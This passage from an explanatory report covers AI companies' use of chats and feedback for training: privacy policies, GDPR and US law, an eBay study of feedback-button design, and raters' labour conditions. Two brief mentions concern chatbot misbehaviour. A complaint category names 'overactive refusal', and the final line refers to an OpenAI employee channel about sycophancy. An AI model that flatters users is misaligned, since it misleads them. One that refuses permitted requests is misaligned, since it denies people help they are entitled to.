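The problem may be especially large for Cursor, which turns on Privacy Mode for all members of a team by default and lets administrators prevent members from turning it off. The updates that Jackson and colleagues describe may therefore depend heavily on data from people working alone, whose projects could differ from a large company's. The researchers don't report what share of Cursor's use is available for training.

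An opt-out from training doesn't necessarily cover tests used in release decisions. OpenAI doesn't specify in its two help pages whether it counts opted-out users' behaviour in A/B tests. If it does, these users can influence which model OpenAI releases, even though their conversations don't change any weights.

### What independent reviews found

For *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed links to other policies and help pages. They sorted the provisions by hand, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

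The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention the subject, so they relied on a notice in its chatbot. Four companies appeared to train on teenagers' chats, although Google did so only if the teenagers opted in. Only Microsoft said it removed details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training.

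Only Anthropic's and Google's documents explicitly listed user feedback as a source of training data. The other four companies' documents either didn't mention it or were ambiguous, so even a careful reader might not have learned whether a thumbs-down could be used for training. A reader of OpenAI's policies would have needed to find at least six documents. The study shows what companies told users and reserved the right to do, but not how much of the data they used.

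Privacy policies for language models don't seem to be getting easier to read. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that they had become much longer, required college-level reading ability and remained vague. New products and regulatory action prompted most of the changes.

### European and American rules

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, a company needs a legal basis to use a conversation that can be linked to a person. Consent is one of six bases in Article 6. It requires a clear affirmative act, and recital 32 rules out silence and pre-ticked boxes. A company that trains on users' conversations by default therefore needs a different basis, usually "legitimate interests". To rely on this basis, the company must show that its purpose is lawful, that it needs the data for that purpose, and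 that people's own interests and rights don't outweigh it.

Google relies on legitimate interests when it uses Gemini chats to improve its models. It relies on consent for audio and Gemini Live recordings, so it doesn't use them for this purpose by default.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can justify using personal data to develop an AI model, but only case by case. This depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used for that purpose. Someone who complains about a recipe probably could not reasonably expect a developer to train on medical questions from earlier that day that were attached to the complaint. Article 9 of the GDPR also sets stricter conditions for information about health, religion or sexual orientation, which people often mention to chatbots. The GDPR applies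 to release checks as well as training if they use personal data.

Article 21 lets people object to uses based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In an undated objection form, Meta promises not to use an objector's public posts or interactions with its AI features to develop future generative models. PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people who used Meta's chatbot could not opt out, and that a form then circulating on social media only let people report personal information in the chatbot's answers. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's December 2025 policy covered prompts, answers and feedback to its AI.

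The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that don't follow their published policies. King and colleagues count three cases in which the agency made a company delete both personal data and the algorithms trained on that data, none involving a large chatbot developer. Such an order would be particularly disruptive for a company that updates its model every few hours, because each version builds on the earlier ones.

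California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see, correct and delete their data and to limit some uses of sensitive information, but it doesn't prohibit collecting the data. Another California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Meta's account of its data appears to follow that law's list of questions closely. In it, Meta confirms that it trains on people's interactions with its AI, but doesn't mention a retention period or a way to refuse.

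### How eBay tested feedback tools

Most of these rules assume that people understand what a feedback button does. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined this in a joint project between academic researchers and eBay, in three stages:

1. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Eight had no way to give feedback, and the researchers compared the designs of the other 32.
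2. They asked 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to score 12 feedback tools on 11 qualities, such as how easy the button was to find. Each employee reviewed three tools, so each tool had about six reviews.
3. They built a clickable prototype for four eBay features and watched 13 eBay customers use it in one-hour video interviews. The customers imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it.

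Many existing tools hid the feedback button in a menu, or showed it only when the user hovered over an answer or pressed and held it. Some accepted positive feedback on the web but only complaints on a phone. The listed reasons for a complaint included jargon such as "overactive refusal". Most products didn't explain how the company would use the feedback or what other data it would collect. If there was a privacy notice, it usually appeared after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and sometimes the vote had already gone through.

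The prototype put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below the answer. Clicking either one opened an optional form with a text box and, for complaints, eight suggested reasons. After sending feedback, customers had six seconds to click a link to withdraw it, but many didn't notice the link.

Many customers expected a complaint to include the answer and the exchange that led to it. But only two mentioned that eBay might also attach information they hadn't entered, such as their location or purchase history. Most weren't troubled by this, and some wanted eBay to know who they were so that it could reply. One objected to sending a record of the session without knowing how far back it went. These conversations were about shopping, but people may feel differently about sharing what they tell a chatbot about their health or marriage.

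### How the form changes the feedback

Customers readily used the thumbs buttons to report an unhelpful answer. When they imagined a more serious problem, such as a harmful answer, some ignored the buttons and looked for a "report" option or customer support. If people behave this way in real products, thumbs data will underrepresent the worst failures, and a low rate of thumbs-down would be poor evidence that a model is safe.

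Customers also disagreed about what they were rating. When an answer combined text with recommended products, some thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below it applied only to the products, some to both the products and the text, and others to the whole feature. A model trained on those ratings could learn to change good text because someone disliked a recommended product. eBay's earlier star ratings for translated titles may have had the same problem.

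Small changes in wording also mattered. Some customers thought the text box for "any other feedback" was only for problems missing from the list. They mostly understood "unsafe" as physical danger, not online harassment. Frik and colleagues recommend combining some categories into one, such as "offensive or biased", which would make reporting easier but give developers less detail.

Extra effort probably reduces the number of responses and may change who responds. For example, people can use Meta's press-and-hold heart only if they know it exists. A compulsory form would favour people who are angry or have time to spare. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend making every detail optional, since a thumbs-down without details is better than an abandoned form.

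The study can't show how large these effects are. The researchers asked customers to report a problem, whereas most real users would move on. All 13 customers were between 36 and 70, and five used eBay's AI features less than once a year. A company could measure the effects by randomly assigning users to different forms while keeping the model the same, so that any difference in approval rates would come from the form.

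### People who are paid to judge

Hired raters know that they are judging a model and have usually agreed to do so for pay. They also get written instructions on what their ratings mean, so they are less likely to rate a product the text describes, such as a pair of shoes, instead of the text itself. But someone who agrees to label text may not know how disturbing it will be, and refusing an assignment can cost them income.

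Billy Perrigo reported the best-known case in *Time* magazine in 2023. OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for harmful text, not to rank a chatbot's answers. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions. Sama said it offered counselling, but the workers found it inadequate. Sama ended the contract early.

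Four interviews are too few to show how common such harm is, but content moderators have reported similar harm. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health.

Even with live feedback, somebody often has to read what users report. Google's reviewers assess whether Gemini's answers were harmful or inaccurate and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve its models. If a clearer "harmful" option produces more reports, the reviewers will probably have to read more disturbing material.

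Consumers' privacy also depends on raters keeping what they read confidential. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but people can still identify themselves in what they write. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the journalists identified at least one user from the material.

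Employees who test a model usually know more about its purpose than contractors do and can explain their objections to the people building it. But the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent warn that employees are unlikely to be able to refuse their employer freely, so testers may find it hard to say no to having their work recorded. GitHub recorded the editing sessions of volunteers, which is better than recording everyone, though volunteers may still feel some pressure.

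Confidentiality can also keep employees' and raters' objections from reaching the public. For example, outsiders learned of OpenAI's Slack channel about sycophancy only when journalists interviewed employees.
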